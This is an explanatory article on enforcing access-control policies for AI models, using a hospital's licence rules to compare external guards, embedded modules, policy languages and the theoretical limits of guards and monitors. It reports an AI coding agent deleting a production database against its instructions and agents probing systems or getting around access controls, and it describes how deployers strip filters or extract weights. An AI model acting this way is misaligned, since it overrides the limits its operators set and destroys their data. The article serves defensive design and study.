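# Machine-Readable Access Control Policies for AI Models: Enforcement by External Guards and Embedded Modules

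## What controlling access to an AI model means

Access control is the part of computer security that determines who may do what to a protected resource and enforces those decisions. For an AI model, it covers who may load the model, send it requests or receive certain answers from it, and under what conditions. An access control policy is a set of rules that software can evaluate to decide which of these actions to allow. Baracaldo (2026) points out in *From Alignment to Access Control* that "policy" can also mean a statute to a lawyer, or the trained model itself to a specialist in reinforcement learning (training by reward). Baracaldo uses the word only for requirements that a machine can enforce once someone has specified them. A privacy law is not a policy in this sense until somebody breaks it down into rules.

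A modern AI model consists mostly of weights, often billions of numbers that are set during training and that the developer stores in files. Inference is the computation that runs an input through those weights to produce an output. Anyone with the files and suitable hardware can perform it. A hospital that wants to use a model can therefore either reach it through a service or run its own copy. With a service, the developer keeps the weights, and the hospital sends questions over a network and receives answers. Running a copy on the hospital's own machines suits places where patient data may not leave the building.

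Most of the difficulty comes from giving out copies of the model. When the developer offers the model as a service, every request passes through systems the developer controls, so the developer can check it, refuse it or close the account. Requests to a copy that someone else runs don't pass through those systems. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews twenty mechanisms for governing models in use and notes that a party hosting its own model can disable the filters around it. Fine-tuning, meaning further training on new examples, can also remove restraint that the developer trained into the weights. The developer also cannot recall a file once other people have copied it.

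### The hospital's five rules

Suppose a company licenses a medical model to a hospital, which receives a copy. The licence contains five rules:

- R1: only the hospital's ward application, version 12 or later, may load the model.
- R2: the model runs only on approved machines.
- R3: only pharmacists may ask for dose calculations.
- R4: the model must not help anyone harm themselves.
- R5: the right to use the model ends when the company revokes it.

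Software needs a more regular format than these sentences, and the usual first step is to describe every request by four parts. The subject is whoever or whatever makes the request, the action is what the subject wants to do, the resource is what the action applies to, and the context is the circumstances, such as the time or place. *Authorization API 1.0* (Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale, 2026), a standard from the OpenID community, requires the first three in every request and leaves context optional. The subject doesn't have to be a person, and in R1 it is an application.

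| Rule | Subject | Action | Resource | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | Ward application, version 12 or later | Load | The model | Any |
| R2 | Any program | Load and run | The model | An approved machine |
| R3 | A pharmacist | Request a dose calculation | The model | Any |
| R4 | Nobody | Obtain help with self-harm | The model's answers | Any |
| R5 | The hospital | Any use | The model | Licence still in force |

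R4 fits the scheme badly because identifying "help with self-harm" requires a judgement about what a text means, whereas software can read a version number directly. R3 has the same problem to a lesser degree, since something has to recognise that a question asks for a dose calculation.

All of this assumes that the system knows who the subject is. RAND's *Access Controls*, an entry in its AI security guide, separates three steps: identification (a claim to be someone), authentication (checking the claim) and authorization (granting or denying the request). A nurse who logs in with a genuine badge and asks for a dose calculation passes authentication but should fail authorization. Some designers confuse the two. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) warns that a service can validate a credential correctly and still allow actions that the approved policy forbids, if nobody has written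 the policy's limits into the service's own checks or placed a check in front of it.

### Roles and attributes

The simplest way to record permissions is a list of names. Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues (2014) observe in *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* that somebody has to remember to remove people from such lists, and that users accumulate privileges where nobody does. In role-based access control, administrators attach permissions to roles and assign people to those roles. R3 becomes a permission of the role "pharmacist", and a new pharmacist needs only the role.

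Attribute-based access control grants or denies a request by evaluating rules that can use any recorded attributes of the subject and the resource, together with conditions in the environment. R1 depends on an application's name and version, R2 on whether a machine has approval, and R5 on the status of a licence. A role is also an attribute, so Hu and colleagues treat role-based control and name lists as special cases of attribute-based control.

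Attribute rules have a clear advantage over roles when a rule combines conditions. The hospital might tighten R3 to require that a pharmacist has passed a dosing course within the past year and works on the patient's ward. With twenty wards, a system that uses only roles would need twenty new ones ("pharmacist, course current, ward 7" and so on), and an administrator would have to move people in and out of them as certificates lapse. Practitioners call this role explosion. An attribute rule needs only three comparisons, and when a certificate lapses, the outcome changes without anyone editing the rule.

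Attribute-based decisions depend on accurate attributes. If the staff directory still lists a pharmacist who left in March, even a correctly written R3 will produce an incorrect approval, meaning one that allows a request the policy forbids. Hu and colleagues add that if a system decides on attributes alone and never records an identity, nobody can later establish who made a given request.

### Loading, asking, learning and acting

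Access to a model can mean four separate things, and a policy that governs one of them may leave the others open.

The model is loaded before any patient or nurse asks it a question. R1, R2 and R5 apply at this point, and they depend on the program, the machine and the licence. A check that runs only at loading cannot control what people ask afterwards or detect a revocation that arrives while the model is running.

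R3 covers sending a query. Under R3, the system must evaluate each request as it arrives, based on who sent it and what they asked for.

Checking questions is not enough to control what knowledge a user receives, because an acceptable question can draw a forbidden answer. For example, a nurse may be allowed to ask whether two drugs interact, but the model may add a dose that the nurse is not allowed to receive. A check on the answer could catch the dose, which a check on the question would miss. R4 mostly concerns this kind of control. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026), a formal treatment of AI safeguards, states a general limit: a safeguard can suppress only events that the system controls, and can decide only on information it observes. A guard that reads only one conversation cannot see the other half of a recipe, which the same person may have obtained elsewhere.

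A model that can call other programs can act through tools. None of the five rules covers this, but it shows clearly how a guard works, because a tool call is a structured message, with a name and parameters, that software can stop and inspect. In *From Intent to Execution Grant*, Wu, Zhang and Wang (2026) argue for checking the finished action, with every parameter filled in, at the last point where a system can still deny it. A model builds an action in stages, from request to plan to call, and they point out that the call may differ materially from what the user asked for. Baracaldo describes a case without such a check, in which an AI coding agent deleted a production database although its instructions clearly told it to change nothing. Baracaldo calls this reliance on a model to obey its instructions "Pretty Please" enforcement. A permission check in front of the database would not have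 depended on the model's compliance.

### The reference monitor

Engineers have had a standard for judging such checks since *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), which reported a panel's findings on US Air Force computers that people with different security clearances needed to share. Existing defences kept strangers out but did little against a legitimate user who wrote a program to take over the operating system. The panel proposed the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do.

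Any implementation must meet three requirements. It must be tamper-proof, since a check that an attacker can alter is worthless. Every access must pass through it, and any program that is exempt becomes part of the security mechanism and has to meet the same requirements. It must also be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, because otherwise they have no grounds for believing that it meets the other two.

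Anderson applied these demands to a commercial system of the day, Honeywell's GCOS III. The hardware confined each user's program to its own region of memory, but not when the operating system did work on the user's behalf, so some accesses went unchecked. Treating the operating system itself as the mechanism would not have met the demands either, because it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify, and security testers had already broken through it several times.

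The same questions apply to the hospital. If R3 is enforced only in the ward application's screens, and a programmer on the hospital network can send queries directly to the inference server, some requests are never checked against the rule. If the hospital's administrators can edit the check, it is not tamper-proof against them. A check that is itself a large neural network is not small enough, however accurate it is, because nobody can test it completely.

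### Deciding and enforcing

Modern systems usually divide the monitor's work between two components. The policy enforcement point intercepts a request, and the policy decision point evaluates it against the policy and returns allow or deny. The enforcement point then carries out that decision. The decision point may be a policy engine, which is deterministic software that evaluates rules written in a formal policy language, or a guard model, which is a language model or classifier that predicts whether the policy allows the request.

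When the nurse types a request for a morphine dose into the ward application, an enforcement point between the application and the model holds the request and sends the decision point a description of it: this user, a dose calculation, this model, application version 12. The decision point looks up her role in the staff directory, evaluates R3 and returns a denial. The enforcement point then drops the request before it reaches the model. In the standard by Gazitt and colleagues, the decision point replies with a single true or false and can include reasons. False means that the request must not go forward, and an error in evaluating a request also counts as false.

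Separating access decisions from their enforcement lets one decision point serve many enforcement points, and lets the owner change a rule in one place. *A Technical Policy Blueprint for Trustworthy Decentralized AI* (2025) bases its architecture on this separation. A policy engine issues packages of permissions, and a "guardian" in front of the model applies them without any information about the reasoning behind them, so the policy can change without changes to the guardian. But the guardian must trust the issuer of the packages, and an attacker who can forge a package can bypass the policy.

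A decision also has no effect unless something enforces it. Wu and colleagues stress that an "allow" from the decision point does not show that the action depended on that decision. If there is another route to the model, the decision point may fail to protect it even when every decision is correct.

### External guards and embedded modules

The two designs differ in where they place the enforcement point. An external guard is separate from the model, and it receives requests or answers and allows or blocks them. An embedded module ships with the model, in its package or its weights, and enforces the policy wherever that copy runs. A practical test is to imagine someone copying what the company delivered onto another machine. The copy would include an embedded module but not an external guard.

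In one awkward case, the company delivers a container, a bundle that holds the weights, the inference software and a small filter program that checks each query. Although the filter runs as a separate process, as an external guard would, it is an embedded module by the test, because a hospital that starts the container on a new machine also starts the filter. It is a weak one, however, because an administrator can extract the weight file and run it under other software without the filter. According to Ansari's analysis, enforcement in the serving software survives changes to the weights unless the person making them also controls that software. At the hospital, one administrator may well control both.

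The other case is a sealed model. The company encrypts the weights, and a loader in the package must fetch the decryption key from the company's server each time it starts. The server first requires attestation, which is signed evidence of the machine's hardware and software, and releases the key only if R1, R2 and R5 hold. This is an embedded module rather than an external guard, even though the decision point is remote, because the encryption that prevents an unlicensed load travels with the file. The server's refusal would not stop someone who already held readable weights. Once the model is loaded, queries need not pass through the server.

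The definitions don't specify who runs the guard. If the hospital puts its own policy engine in front of its copy of the model, that engine is an external guard. It is useful for controlling staff access, but it doesn't protect the company against the hospital.

### Three adversaries

Whether a design works depends on whom it has to stop. An outsider has no permission at all, like a stranger probing the hospital's server over the internet. A permitted user has a valid login but tries to go beyond what it allows, such as the nurse who wants a dose calculation or a pharmacist who words a question to draw out advice that R4 forbids. An operator controls the machine that holds the weights, and could be the hospital's system administrator, the hospital itself after the company revokes its licence, or a cloud company.

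Anderson considered outsiders and malicious users but not the operator, because the reference monitor presupposes adequate physical protection of the machine. That assumption was reasonable for the Air Force, which owned its computers. When a copy of a model is licensed, however, the party that R2 and R5 are meant to bind has physical control of the machine. An outsider can also become an operator by stealing a readable weight file and running it at home, where the thief's queries never reach the hospital's guard.

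Ansari rates each of the study's twenty mechanisms against users and against deployers (operators who run the model for others) at three levels of capability, the highest being that of a state. The ratings give a rough measure of how much harder deployers are to stop than users.

| Adversary | Low capability | Medium capability | High capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | 13 of 20 adequate | 6 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
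| Deployer | 9 of 20 adequate | 2 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

These are one researcher's judgements, not the results of attacks, and a second rater checked only a sample of the study's separate ratings of technical readiness. The ordering is still hard to dispute, because a deployer can switch off anything that depends on the deployer's cooperation. Output filtering, the most familiar safeguard, is rated adequate only against users and deployers of low capability. Only attestation from protected hardware and cryptographic signing of tool calls hold against a deployer of medium capability, and both rely on keys that such a deployer cannot easily forge.

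## Writing access rules that software can evaluate

A policy engine can only compare values, so whoever writes a policy for it has to reduce each sentence of the licence to comparisons. Under R1, for example, only the hospital's ward application, version 12 or later, may load the model. The subject, action and resource carry over directly, and "version 12 or later" becomes a condition that the recorded version number is at least 12. The word "only" is easy to leave out, because a rule that lets the ward application load the model doesn't by itself stop anything else from loading it. Policy languages differ in whether the author has to state that denial explicitly.

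### Five languages

OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0* (2013), an industry standard, expresses rules as conditions on attributes. A draft successor, OASIS's *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026), keeps that model but does not tie it to the XML file format. Each rule has an effect, Permit or Deny, and usually a condition. A policy groups rules, specifies a procedure for combining their results, and can attach duties for the enforcement point. R3 becomes a Permit rule whose condition is that the attribute "role" includes "pharmacist".

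W3C's *ODRL Information Model 2.2* (2018), a web standard for digital rights, is closer to a contract. An ODRL agreement names the party granting rights and the party receiving them, and lists permissions, prohibitions and duties. A duty can have a consequence. In one of the standard's examples, a person must delete a document, and if they fail to, they must still delete it and also pay ten euros to a charity. A prohibition can have a remedy, which applies once someone has broken the prohibition. The company could use ODRL to state that the hospital must erase its copy after revocation, and what the hospital owes if it doesn't. Such a clause is of little use to a check that must immediately allow or block a request.

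Rego is the language of Open Policy Agent, a widely used policy engine. It derives from Datalog, a logic programming language, and lets an author compute a decision from any structured data the system supplies, such as a count of the dose calculations made during a shift. Cedar, developed at Amazon Web Services, has a narrower design in which every policy either permits or forbids something (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024, *Cedar*). It has no general loops or side effects, so evaluation always finishes and the order of the policies makes no difference.

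OpenFGA determines permissions from relationships. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,594 requests from public OpenFGA and Cedar examples, and two of them show when a relationship grants permission and when it doesn't. In one, Diana may view an expense claim because she submitted it, submitters count as editors, and editors count as viewers. In the other, Bob owns a document inside a folder, but that doesn't give him the right to view the folder. A hospital could use the same mechanism to link a pharmacist to a ward team, the team to a ward, and the ward to a patient.

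| Language | What it expresses most directly | A hospital rule that suits it |
|---|---|---|
| XACML and ACAL | Conditions on attributes, with duties attached to the decision | R3, with a log entry for every dose calculation |
| ODRL | Permissions, prohibitions and duties between parties | R5, with a duty to delete the copy |
| Rego | General logic over structured data | A limit on dose calculations per shift |
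| Cedar | Permit and forbid rules over attributes and groups | R1, R3 and R5 as they stand |
| OpenFGA | Paths of relationships | Pharmacists may ask only about patients on their own wards |

The boundaries between these policy languages are not strict. Cutler and colleagues, for instance, rewrote two OpenFGA models in Cedar. In their own comparison on three example applications, Cedar returned decisions roughly 29 to 35 times faster than OpenFGA and 43 to 81 times faster than Rego.

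### Three hospital rules in Cedar

A Cedar policy starts with its effect, `permit` or `forbid`. The scope follows in brackets and limits the principal (Cedar's word for the subject), the action and the resource. Optional `when` and `unless` clauses add conditions.

```
// R1: the ward application, version 12 or later, may load the model
permit (
  principal == Application::"ward",
  action == Action::"load",
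  resource == Model::"medical"
)
when { principal has version && principal.version >= 12 };

// R3: pharmacists may ask for dose calculations
permit (
  principal in Role::"pharmacist",
  action == Action::"calculateDose",
  resource == Model::"medical"
);

// R5: nobody may use the model unless the licence is active
forbid (
  principal,
  action,
  resource == Model::"medical"
)
unless { resource has licence && resource.licence == "active" };
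```

R3 relies on another component to label the question as a dose calculation. R4 is missing because it depends on what a text means, a difficulty covered in the next section.

Suppose Amina, a pharmacist, asks for a dose calculation. The hospital's data list her in the pharmacist group and the model's licence as "active". Cedar first checks each policy's scope. R1 doesn't match because its action is loading. R3 matches on all three parts and has no further condition, so it evaluates to true. R5 matches every request involving this model, so Cedar evaluates its `unless` clause. The licence attribute exists and equals "active", so the clause is true and the prohibition doesn't apply. Because one permit policy is satisfied and no forbid policy is, Cedar returns Allow and lists R3 as the determining policy.

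The next day the company revokes the licence, the recorded status changes to "revoked", and Amina repeats her question. R3 is still satisfied, but R5's `unless` clause is now false, so R5 applies too. One satisfied forbid policy overrides any number of satisfied permits, so the answer is Deny, and the response lists R5.

A nurse who asks for a dose while the licence is active is denied for a different reason. No forbid policy applies to her, but no permit policy does either, and Cedar denies any request that no policy explicitly permits. The same thing happens to a doctor who asks whether two drugs interact, because none of the three policies permits ordinary questions. The Cedar policy needs a fourth rule to permit them, even though nobody drafting the licence would have thought to mention them. Under default deny, a forgotten permit rule causes a false denial, and the doctor will complain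 about it, though people seldom complain about an incorrect approval.

Default deny also enforces the "only" in R1 and R3, as long as nobody adds another permit. If the hospital can write its own policies, an administrator could permit a test program to load the model, and R1 as written would not prevent it. The company would do better to add a forbid policy that stops anything except the ward application at version 12 or later from loading the model. That policy applies no matter what permits anyone adds later.

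### Missing attributes and conflicting rules

The `has` test in R5 ensures that the engine denies the request when the licence record is missing, because a missing record makes the `unless` clause false. A more natural way to write R5 is to forbid use when `resource.licence == "revoked"`. But if the record is missing, Cedar cannot evaluate that comparison and reports an error, and Cedar's authorizer skips any policy that produces an error. Skipping a permit policy can only lead to a refusal, but skipping a forbid policy may let through a request that the policy should have blocked. Here, Amina would keep her access for as long as the record stayed missing.

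Cedar's designers considered denying every request when any policy has an error. They decided against it because one faulty addition to a hundred working policies could then shut an application down. Cedar's response lists the errors, so an application can still choose to refuse the request. Cedar also has a validator that checks policies against a schema, which declares the attributes each type of thing has. The validator rejects a policy that reads an optional attribute without first testing for it. Cutler and colleagues used the proof assistant Lean to prove that a validated policy will not fail in this way. The proof assumes that the data match the schema and that everything a policy refers to exists, so the guarantee does not hold if a hospital feeds in malformed records.

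In ACAL, the policy author decides for each attribute what happens when it is missing. By default, a missing attribute counts as an empty collection of values, but the author can make it produce an Indeterminate result instead. The other possible results are Permit, Deny and, for requests that no rule covers, NotApplicable. An enforcement point with a "deny bias" refuses access when the result is Indeterminate or NotApplicable. The specification does not define what an enforcement point without a bias does in these two cases, so a policy author who relies on default deny has to know how somebody else configured the enforcement point.

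Knowing the settings is also necessary when policies conflict. For example, the hospital's policy might permit pharmacists to use the model while the company's policy denies everyone after revocation. ACAL's deny-overrides procedure would then deny pharmacists access, permit-overrides would still allow it, and first-applicable would apply whichever policy comes first in the list. ODRL lets the author give priority to permissions or to prohibitions, but if the author sets no priority, a conflict voids the entire policy, including duties unrelated to the conflict.

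Cedar's fixed order of precedence avoids these choices, but it doesn't detect rules that are broader than their author intended. Cutler and colleagues built a tool that can help find such mistakes. It translates two sets of policies into logical formulas and uses a solver to search for a request that one set allows and the other denies. In their example, a developer rewrote the rules of a to-do application so that interns could not create lists, and the tool found that the new version also stopped interns from viewing the lists they owned. Encoding and solving such queries took 75 milliseconds on average. The company could use the same method to check whether a hospital's edited policy allows anything that the licensed one denied.

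### Duties attached to a decision

The hospital may want a log entry for every dose calculation, which a bare allow or deny cannot express. ACAL lets the decision point return a task, called an obligation, along with its decision. The enforcement point may grant access only if it understands the obligation and can and will carry it out, so if the log server is down, the pharmacist cannot get the dose calculation. A hospital that would rather lose a log entry than delay treatment could attach the task as "advice", which the enforcement point may ignore. OASIS has not standardised any obligations, so the policy's author and the builder of the enforcement point have to agree on what "log" means. Cedar's response contains only the decision and diagnostics, which leaves logging to the application.

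In *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)*, Raghav, Pandi and colleagues (2026) at the company SuperAgentX AI extend this idea to AI agents that act through tools. They take their request format from Cedar. Their evaluation function is Eval(q, Π) = (d, Γ), in which q is the request, Π the set of policies, d the decision and Γ the obligations that the applicable policies generate. These obligations can include human approval, an audit record, a notification or a compliance check. Other components, such as threat detectors and risk scorers, supply facts for the evaluation. The paper acknowledges that XACML already had obligations, so its contribution is mostly a shared framework for the obligations that AI systems require. Its abstract describes a method of evaluation but reports no measurements.

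Human approval fits the scheme less well than logging does. If a second pharmacist must approve any unusually large dose, the approval has to come before the model answers, so a decision of "allow, with an obligation" requires the enforcement point to hold the request until the pharmacist approves it. Alternatively, the policy can make approval a condition, deny the first attempt, and allow a second one that arrives with a record of who approved it, which requires no new mechanism. The approval should then name the exact patient, drug and question, or a pharmacist could reuse it for something else.

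### Who vouches for the facts

The application that calls Cedar supplies the values "pharmacist", "12" and "active", and Cedar cannot check them. If the program loading the model reports its own version number, an altered copy of version 9 can report 12, and R1 will allow it.

ACAL goes a little further by letting a rule name the required issuer of an attribute. R3 could require that the role "pharmacist" come from the hospital's staff directory. If a rule names no issuer, the engine accepts a matching attribute from any source. The engine checks a named issuer only by comparing two pieces of text, so another component has to verify a signature or a secure connection before the name can be trusted.

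A restriction on purpose is even harder to evaluate. If the licence allowed the model "for clinical use only", any of the five languages could represent that as a value to compare, but a match would show only that somebody had filled in the field. *A Technical Policy Blueprint for Trustworthy Decentralized AI* has users collect evidence before they ask for access, such as signatures from designated people, identification or proof of payment. A rule for clinical use could follow this approach by replacing the purpose with facts that someone can vouch for: the patient is currently on the ward, the pharmacist belongs to the care team, and a doctor has an open prescription for the drug. The hospital's records system could sign all three. These facts make clinical use likely, but they don't prevent the pharmacist from later copying the model's answer into a research file. The company has to rely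 on duties and penalties in the contract for that.

### Turning prose into rules

A person can translate five licence rules by hand, but a hospital's own policies can run to hundreds of sentences, so several groups have tried using language models to translate them. *Natural Language Access Control (NLAC)* (2026), a study of help-desk requests, found accuracies from 24.2% to 96.9% across models of different sizes, including OpenAI's now dated GPT-4.1 family. Several models handled simple requests almost perfectly, but only the most capable could handle abstract ones.

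In *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026) translated 372 statements into Rego. A single prompt produced a correct policy for 15.3% of them, and their own system did so for 50.3%. Their system first extracts the subject, action, resource and conditions, checks these against a list of permitted terms, and then generates and tests the code. They counted a policy as correct only if it compiled, satisfied a style checker and passed tests of both allowed and denied requests. Some failures may therefore have been harmless, and a policy could pass without matching the full meaning of the original statement.

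Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy describe errors that a compiler accepts. A model drops a qualifier such as "for their team", or turns "the assigned nurse" into any nurse. It may also leave out the line that makes denial the default in Rego. A request that matches no rule then gets the result "undefined", which some enforcement points treat as permission. The single prompt got 37.5% of denial rules right, and the full system got 87.5%. The full system therefore still got one denial rule in eight wrong, although they write that their safeguards reduce such failures to zero on this dataset.

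*Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (Habib, Zhang and Haider, 2026) reports much better results from giving the model a smaller task. The model only fills in a fixed template for each sentence, and ordinary software compiles the result into a graph of users, resources and permissions, in a format called NGAC. A second step turns each rule back into English and asks a model whether the original sentence states it. The researchers judged 95.7% of 714 sentences to be faithfully translated, without knowing which method had produced which output. The check flagged 10.5% of the sentences, about 75, for human review and caught 26 of the 31 errors, so a reviewer who read only the flagged sentences would have missed five wrong rules. Tests of structure alone are far less effective. In the group's earlier system, they caught 9.2% of deliberately planted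 errors of meaning, such as a rule that gave access to a patient's whole record where the sentence allowed only an identifier.

Even a faithfully translated rule can be enforced incorrectly if the engine cannot evaluate every part of it. The Policy Machine, the reference software for NGAC, cannot check conditions, so Habib and colleagues export them as comments. R1 would then let any version of the ward application load the model. They also tested a stricter export that omits every permission with a condition, but then even version 12 could not load the model.

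## Which rules can be enforced without error

R3 and R4 in the licence both forbid the model to give certain help. Software can settle most of R3 by looking up a role in the staff directory, which gives the same result every time. R4 is harder to enforce because it forbids help with self-harm, and no directory lists the answers that count as such help. For example, the same correct answer about how much paracetamol damages the liver helps both a doctor treating an overdose and a patient planning one.

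### Strict and fuzzy rules, hard and soft enforcement

Baracaldo places policies on two scales, one for how they are defined and one for how they are enforced. A definition can be strict, often written in a formal language such as XACML, or fuzzy, written in ordinary language without exact boundaries. Enforcement can be hard, meaning deterministic and often backed by a guarantee, or soft, meaning it relies on a machine learning model that is sometimes wrong. A list of forbidden words is strict, and a text search can enforce it. "Prevent hateful speech" is fuzzy and needs a trained classifier. Baracaldo considers both pairings suitable and recommends against soft enforcement of a strict rule where a hard mechanism exists.

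A fuzzy rule can be hard-enforced only if someone replaces it with a strict one. The company could ban fifty phrases under R4, and a filter would enforce that list perfectly. But the filter would still pass a dangerous answer that was worded differently and block a leaflet about suicide prevention.

The company could also write R3 into the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. This is soft enforcement of a strict rule, because the instruction is just another input to the model and no separate component stops an answer that ignores it. A nurse's claim "I am a pharmacist" is also just input, and the model has no staff directory to check it against. Baracaldo notes that models break such instructions even when nobody attacks them, and that a missing file or an error page has led agents to probe systems without permission or get around access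 controls. Attackers can also word requests to override the instructions or hide new ones in documents that the model reads.

A prompt can still guide the model towards acceptable behaviour. Prompts are attractive because anyone can write any rule into them, but this also makes them easy to mistake for enforcement. Training a model to respect permissions, which a later section covers, makes compliance more likely but still does not guarantee it.

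### A limit on guards that read text

A better guard model would make fewer mistakes on R4, but Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) prove in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that for some policies no improvement can remove every mistake.

In this framework, a policy is a set of forbidden outputs. A guard is any program that takes a prompt and an output and always finishes with a verdict of block or pass. It is sound if it blocks every forbidden output, permissive if it passes every permitted one, and exact if it does both. Either property alone is trivial to achieve, because a guard that blocks everything is sound and a guard that passes everything is permissive. A policy is decidable if some algorithm can take any text, always finish, and correctly determine whether the policy forbids it.

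The theorem concerns a model that can emit any finite string, given a suitable prompt and suitable random choices. An exact guard exists for such a model if and only if the policy is decidable. If an algorithm decides the policy, it can serve as the guard. For the converse, suppose someone has an exact guard and wants to know whether the policy forbids a particular text.

1. Run the model on every combination of prompt and random choices, in a fixed order, until it produces the text. The search must end, because the model can emit every string.
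2. Give the guard the text together with the prompt that produced it.
3. Read off the verdict. The text is a real output for that prompt, so an exact guard classifies it correctly.

This procedure always finishes with the right answer, so it decides the policy. Therefore, if no algorithm can decide the policy, no exact guard exists for it. The search might take too long to be practical, but the proof requires only that it eventually finish.

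Every guard for an undecidable policy is wrong about infinitely many outputs. If a guard were wrong about only finitely many, adding a list of corrections would turn it into an algorithm that decides the policy, and no such algorithm exists. A sound guard errs only by blocking permitted outputs, and a permissive guard errs only by passing forbidden ones. The same limit applies to a language model used as a guard, because it is also a program.

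A ban on listed phrases is decidable, since software can find them in one pass through the text, but a ban on programs that would cause harm when run is undecidable. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it eventually stops. If a step that deletes patient records is added to the end of a harmless program, the new program does harm exactly when the original one stops. A perfect detector of harmful programs could therefore be used to determine whether any such original program stops, which Turing's proof rules out.

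None of this proves that R4 is undecidable. Amer and colleagues show that no exact guard exists for messages that would lead an idealised recipient to act harmfully, but their recipient carries out any instructions exactly, with unlimited time and memory. They say their result is not a theorem about persuading people. The theorem also requires a set of texts, and R4 isn't one yet. The company could make it one by defining "help with self-harm" as whatever a certain classifier flags. The policy would then be decidable and the classifier would enforce it without error, but the rule would include the classifier's mistakes.

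### How much the theorem rules out

Real models stop at some maximum length, so they have finitely many possible outputs. An exact guard therefore exists, if only as a table with a verdict for each output. But a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments has about 10^500 possible answers that are 100 fragments long, far too many to list in a table. For an undecidable policy, no single algorithm can produce a correct guard for every length limit. A good guard for one particular system may still be possible, and it may not need much computation.

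The theorem also gives no lower bound on average error, because the infinitely many mistakes may all fall on texts that nobody ever sees. Amer and colleagues show that for any fixed pattern of use and any error rate above zero, some guard blocks every forbidden output and wrongly blocks permitted ones less often than that rate. The guard passes the permitted texts within a finite set that covers nearly all use, and blocks everything else. Building it requires first classifying that set correctly, and no general algorithm can do this for an undecidable policy. How often existing guard models err has to be measured, and a later section covers this.

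A guard with a low average error can still fail often against someone who is trying to get a forbidden answer. Let α be the share of uses that come from an adversary, σ the chance that the adversary gets a forbidden output past the guard, and λ the smallest loss that such an output causes. The expected loss per use is then at least α × σ × λ, whatever the average error in ordinary use. If one use in 1,000 comes from an attacker who succeeds half the time, at least one use in 2,000 ends in a forbidden answer, even if the guard almost never errs on the ward's normal questions.

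### Watching actions instead of text

In this theory, a monitor watches a program while it runs and can stop it before each action. Amer and colleagues prove that an exact monitor exists if and only if an algorithm can decide whether a finite sequence of actions is forbidden. That condition is often easy to meet. For example, if the rule forbids deleting patient records, the monitor checks just before each action whether it would delete one. It doesn't have to predict from the program's text whether a deletion will happen.

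*Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) explains that checking a program before it runs can enforce only decidable properties exactly, while a monitor can enforce some undecidable ones by waiting until the forbidden event is about to occur. But the monitor may have to stop a job partway through, and somebody then has to undo the completed work.

Monitoring cannot enforce R4 without error either. The harmful action under R4 is showing an answer to a person, so the monitor must judge the text before delivery and has the same limit as a guard.

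The question of which policies a monitor can enforce at all goes back to Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000). Schneider considered monitors that observe only the steps a program has taken and the one it is about to take, and that can only halt the program. These monitors can enforce only safety properties, which are rules broken at a definite moment by an identifiable bad event, with no way to repair the violation later. Access control is a safety property because the bad event is an attempt to perform an unacceptable operation. A safety property can also depend on what the program did earlier. For example, to forbid sending messages after reading a file, the monitor starts in a state that allows everything, moves to a second state when the program reads a file, and then halts the program if it tries to send a message.

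Limits on what a user can infer fall outside this class. Whether an answer reveals a patient's diagnosis depends on what the model would have answered had the diagnosis been different, and a monitor observes only the run that took place. Systems that aim to prevent such leaks enforce a stricter rule, such as the ban on sending, and so also block some harmless messages. A monitor that can only halt a program also cannot make it act. In Schneider's example, a monitor can prevent a seller from turning to other business after taking a customer's money, but it cannot make the seller deliver. Monitors that can also suppress or insert actions enforce a larger class of policies, as *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) recounts when it applies this theory to AI agents that use tools.

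A monitor can observe some events but not prevent them. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) gives the passing of time and the assignment of roles as examples. A monitor can enforce "no login for three minutes after a failure", because it can refuse logins until enough time has passed. It cannot enforce "answer every request within three minutes", because it cannot prevent the deadline from arriving. Revocation under R5 is another event that the guard cannot prevent, though it can refuse every request once it is notified. A clause that gives the hospital thirty days to erase its copy is a deadline, so no monitor of this kind can enforce it.

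### What the guard can see

A guard that lacks the necessary facts may be unable to enforce a rule without error, even if the rule is strict and decidable. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* gives the exact condition for a guard to accept all acceptable requests and no others: any situations the guard cannot tell apart must call for the same decision. If two situations call for different decisions and a sound guard cannot tell them apart, it has to refuse in both.

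R1 fails this test when the guard relies on the version number that the loading program reports, since that number can be the same for an altered copy and a genuine one. Further computation cannot distinguish the two, so the guard needs other information, such as a signature that the altered copy cannot produce.

The guard fails on the paracetamol question in the same way. A guard that reads only the text gets the same question and answer whether the reader is a doctor or a patient at risk. A more capable guard model would not help, but the reader's login might. Some of R4's errors therefore come from missing facts about the reader, some of which the hospital can supply.

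### Writing a fuzzy rule as an error rate

Amer and colleagues recommend replacing "never" in a rule defined by meaning or effect with an acceptable rate for each kind of error. The rule should also describe the normal use and the attackers for which those rates hold, and name someone to review the mistakes. "The model must not help anyone harm themselves" is a promise that nobody can show they have kept. With invented numbers, R4 might become:

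- In ordinary ward use, the guard misses at most 1 in 1,000 answers that two clinicians would both call help with self-harm.
- It blocks at most 1 in 200 answers that both would call acceptable.
- A skilled tester with 100 attempts at each of 50 forbidden requests succeeds on at most two of them.
- A named clinician reviews disputed cases each week and can change the rule.

Each of the first three lines specifies something a tester can measure. For the first, the company would need to test about 3,000 independent forbidden answers from representative use, with no misses, to support a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence. The second is there because a refusal can also do harm. Amer and colleagues object to treating refusals as automatically safe, and a refusal could, for example, deny a doctor information needed to treat a poisoned patient. The third needs its own test, because results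 from ordinary use are weak evidence of how well the system withstands an attacker.

### Sorting the five rules

| Rule | What software can decide exactly | What the guard must be able to observe | What remains a judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
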